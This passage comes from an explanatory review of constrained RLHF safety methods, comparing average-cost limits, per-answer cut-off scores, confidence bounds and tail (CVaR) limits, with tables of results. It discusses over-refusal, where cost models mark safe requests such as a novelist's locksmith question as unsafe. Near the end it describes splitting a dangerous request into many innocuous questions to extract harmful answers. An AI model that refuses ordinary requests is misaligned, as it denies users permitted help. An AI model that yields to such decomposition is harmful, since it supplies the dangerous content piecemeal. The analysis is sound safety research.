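| Liu and colleagues, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 | 22% |
| Liu and colleagues, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 | 49% |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats the spread as a standard deviation and the scores as normally distributed. Liu and colleagues pick the model with λ = 0.4 as the best because it earns the most reward while staying within the limit of zero. But it probably gives harmful answers about half the time. They note that their objective concerns the expected cost and puts less emphasis on its variance.

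### Cutting each score off at zero

The remedy that Peng and colleagues propose is to replace every negative harm score with zero before averaging. The scores −10 and +5 become 0 and 5, and their average is 2.5 instead of −2.5. The average of the cut-off scores is zero only if no answer scores above zero, so a limit of zero on this average is a limit on every answer. Each round of training has four steps:

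1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score each answer.
2. The software sorts the answers into safe ones, which score zero or less, and unsafe ones.
3. Safe answers push the model towards more helpfulness and nothing else. Unsafe answers push it towards higher reward minus λ times harm.
4. λ rises in proportion to the batch's average cut-off score, up to a maximum.

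Safe answers no longer earn credit toward the limit, so the model gains nothing by making them vaguer or more cautious. Because the budget is zero, λ can never fall. The model can't meet the limit exactly, since a language model gives some probability to almost any text. λ also has a maximum, so the reward for a slightly harmful answer can still outweigh the penalty, as it can under any finite penalty.

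The table compares this method with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages under an average limit. Changes in helpfulness are relative to the starting model.

| Starting model | Training | Average harm score | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4o) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% | – |
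| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% | −0.71 |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 81% | 60% | −0.19 |
| | Cut-off score | −13.85 | 96% | 72% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 42% | 22% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 54% | 25% | +2.90 |
| | Cut-off score | −12.43 | 91% | 69% | +0.16 |

On Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF kept average harm almost 7 points below its limit, but 23% of its answers were still unsafe. The cut-off reduced that share to 9% without making the model less helpful than the starting model. SACPO gained much more helpfulness on Llama 3.2-3B but exceeded the limit.

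The cost model used for the fourth column also guided the training, so the GPT-4o ratings are a useful check. They are lower partly because most of the prompts were harder, such as malicious instructions and requests for hateful text. They support the same conclusion about the cut-off, but 28% to 31% of the model's answers still failed. Those prompts also provide little evidence about whether the model refuses ordinary requests more often.

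### More certainty about the same average

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the average limit but try to reduce the risk that a model meets it by luck. During training, the average harm score plus a multiple of its spread must stay within the limit. Afterwards, the method scores the model's answers to prompts it had set aside. It releases the model only if a 90% upper confidence bound on the average is within the limit, and otherwise returns no model.

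In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, no released model broke the limit. This puts the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate at about 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model once at each of five limits from 0 to −12. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

The guarantee covers only the average. Suppose a model's scores had an average of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.70, like those of the model with λ = 0.4. With 4,000 test prompts, the 90% confidence margin would be about 0.34, giving an upper bound of −0.24, so the model would pass a limit of zero. The test would be correct about the average, even though the model gives harmful answers about half the time. Training against the spread makes such a model less likely, but the final test doesn't rule it out.

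Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty weight that applies only while the average is over the limit. If the weight is large enough, the model can't benefit from exceeding the limit by more than a small amount ε, because the penalty would be greater than any reward it could gain. Their theorem sets the weight at R_max/ε, where rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. Over that range, reward could rise by as much as 2R_max, so the weight should be 2R_max/ε. In practice they use a moderate value chosen by experiment.

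This method also sets negative values to zero, but only after averaging. Scores of −10 and +5 average −2.5, which becomes zero, so there is no penalty. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety on average and not for each answer, and argue that limiting the worst answer would make training brittle. Human raters comparing harmlessness preferred their model in 677 comparisons and Safe RLHF in 455, with 40 ties. Because they changed both the cost model and the penalty, the result doesn't show which change helped.

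In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged. Their software generates several answers and picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times harm. A simple search on a small set of prompts can find λ because the average harm score never rises as λ rises. The ideal policy's average harm score is exactly at the limit whenever the best λ is above zero, as complementary slackness requires. They describe the limit as a soft constraint and warn that λ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from those used to set it.

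*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets the stricter requirement that every version of the model run during training, including those used only to explore, must meet all the harmlessness limits. Good rounds can then no longer offset bad ones, but the limits still apply to expected harm.

### Limits on the tail

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's full set of harm scores before and after training. The method sorts both sets and pairs the scores by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest. Wherever the trained model's score is lower, the method counts the gap, and the average of these gaps must be at least 10. The designer can give the highest scores more weight, and putting all the weight on the worst share of answers gives a version of CVaR.

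The unweighted version doesn't prevent compensation, because it ignores the ranks at which the trained model is worse. Suppose every answer scored 0 before training, and afterwards half score −30 and the other half score +20, which is harmful. The counted gaps average 15, which meets the requirement even though half of the answers have become harmful. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds fully only when the ignored gaps are zero, and that these gaps typically shrink towards zero during training.

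Several weightings were tested on a 3-billion-parameter model, with three training runs each. The cost model rated 55% of answers safe before training, 93% after Safe RLHF and 92% under the unweighted version. The CVaR version reached 97%, but it was less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average harm score. Three versions that give some weight to every rank but emphasize the highest harm scores reached 96% and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

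On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, the advantage was smaller. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the CVaR version was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts and more harmful on 25%, with ties on the rest. These rates varied by several percentage points between runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

Tail methods also need many samples, because they use only the worst answers. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) presents a method that learns to sample bad outputs more often, so training has more failures to correct.

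CVaR can also apply to the reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes maximizing the average reward of the lowest-reward share of answers. This improves the weakest answers but reduces harm only as far as the reward reflects it.

SafeDPO, which *BSO* (2026) describes, uses neither averages nor harm scores. It starts from pairs of answers that people have ranked and labelled as safe or unsafe. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the method swaps their ranking so that the safe answer ranks higher. Harmless answers elsewhere cannot offset an unsafe answer in such a pair. But SafeDPO has no harm budget, so anyone who needs a stated limit has to measure the trained model separately.

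### The harm score is learned too

All the methods that limit a harm score depend on a cost model that makes mistakes. Dai and colleagues trained one on data from all three rounds, and it classified 86% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. Its choice of the more harmful of two answers matched the human choice 70% of the time. People agreed with each other on such comparisons only about 67% of the time, so some of the error comes from the labels.

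Pandit and colleagues found much worse results on their own prompts. They scored 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model and had experts check the ones rated safe. The Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 answers safe, of which 86 were. Their own cost model rated 786 safe, of which 714 were, so the older model had wrongly rated several hundred safe answers as unsafe. One of these advised a novelist to have a character call a locksmith. The test favoured the newer model because Pandit and colleagues built both, but the older model also did badly on XSTest, an outside set of prompts that checks whether models treat safe requests as unsafe.

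They trace part of the problem to how the cost model learns. Five answers to a prompt give ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A safe answer can then get a predicted cost above zero, which marks it as unsafe, just because the other answers are safer.

Zero has an even weaker meaning in the high-confidence method, because the cost model there learns only from comparisons. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so nothing in that training makes zero the line between safe and unsafe. The confidence test can therefore be statistically valid even though the limit it checks has no clear meaning.

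The cut-off at zero makes these errors matter more. Suppose every answer is harmless and deserves a score of −2, but the cost model adds random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The average is still −2, because the errors cancel. About a third of the answers get a positive score, however, and setting the negative scores to zero raises the average to about 1.2. Training then penalizes the model for harmless answers, and the model may learn to avoid words that raise the score. A limit on every answer therefore needs a more accurate harm score than a limit on the average does.

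### From small models to current ones

These researchers trained small language models. The largest had about 7 billion parameters, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still uses the average limit as the standard formulation, tests it on a model with 70 million. Before safety training, many of the models gave harmful answers to about half of the test prompts. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current commercial assistants, which are much larger and have usually had far more safety training.

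Safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average regardless of size, however, and the problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose 99% of a model's answers score −10 and 1% score +20. The average is −9.7, so a limit of zero has no effect and λ falls towards zero. Training then does almost nothing to reduce the remaining 1%, which is 10,000 harmful answers in every million. A cut-off limit, which counts negative scores as zero, would still penalize these answers because the average would be 0.2.

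More capable training could also use up slack that weaker training leaves. Some of the slack in these experiments came from the training settings. When Peng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B with Safe RLHF, the software kept λ at 1 or above, so the penalty continued after average harm had dropped far below the limit. A developer who removed that floor to gain helpfulness would move the model closer to the limit, where Liu and colleagues' best model ended up.

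Whether a model meets an average limit depends on the mix of prompts. Dai and colleagues trained on both ordinary and dangerous questions, and a larger share of ordinary questions would lower the average if the cost model scores the answers to them below zero. After release, users choose the prompts, and someone trying to extract harmful answers will send only prompts on which the model fails. The high-confidence guarantee rests on the explicit assumption that prompts in use resemble those in training.

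Dai and colleagues trained on single exchanges, but current assistants hold long conversations and carry out tasks in many steps. A user could split a dangerous request into ten questions whose answers each score just below zero. Every answer would pass even the cut-off limit, so the limit would have to apply to the whole conversation.
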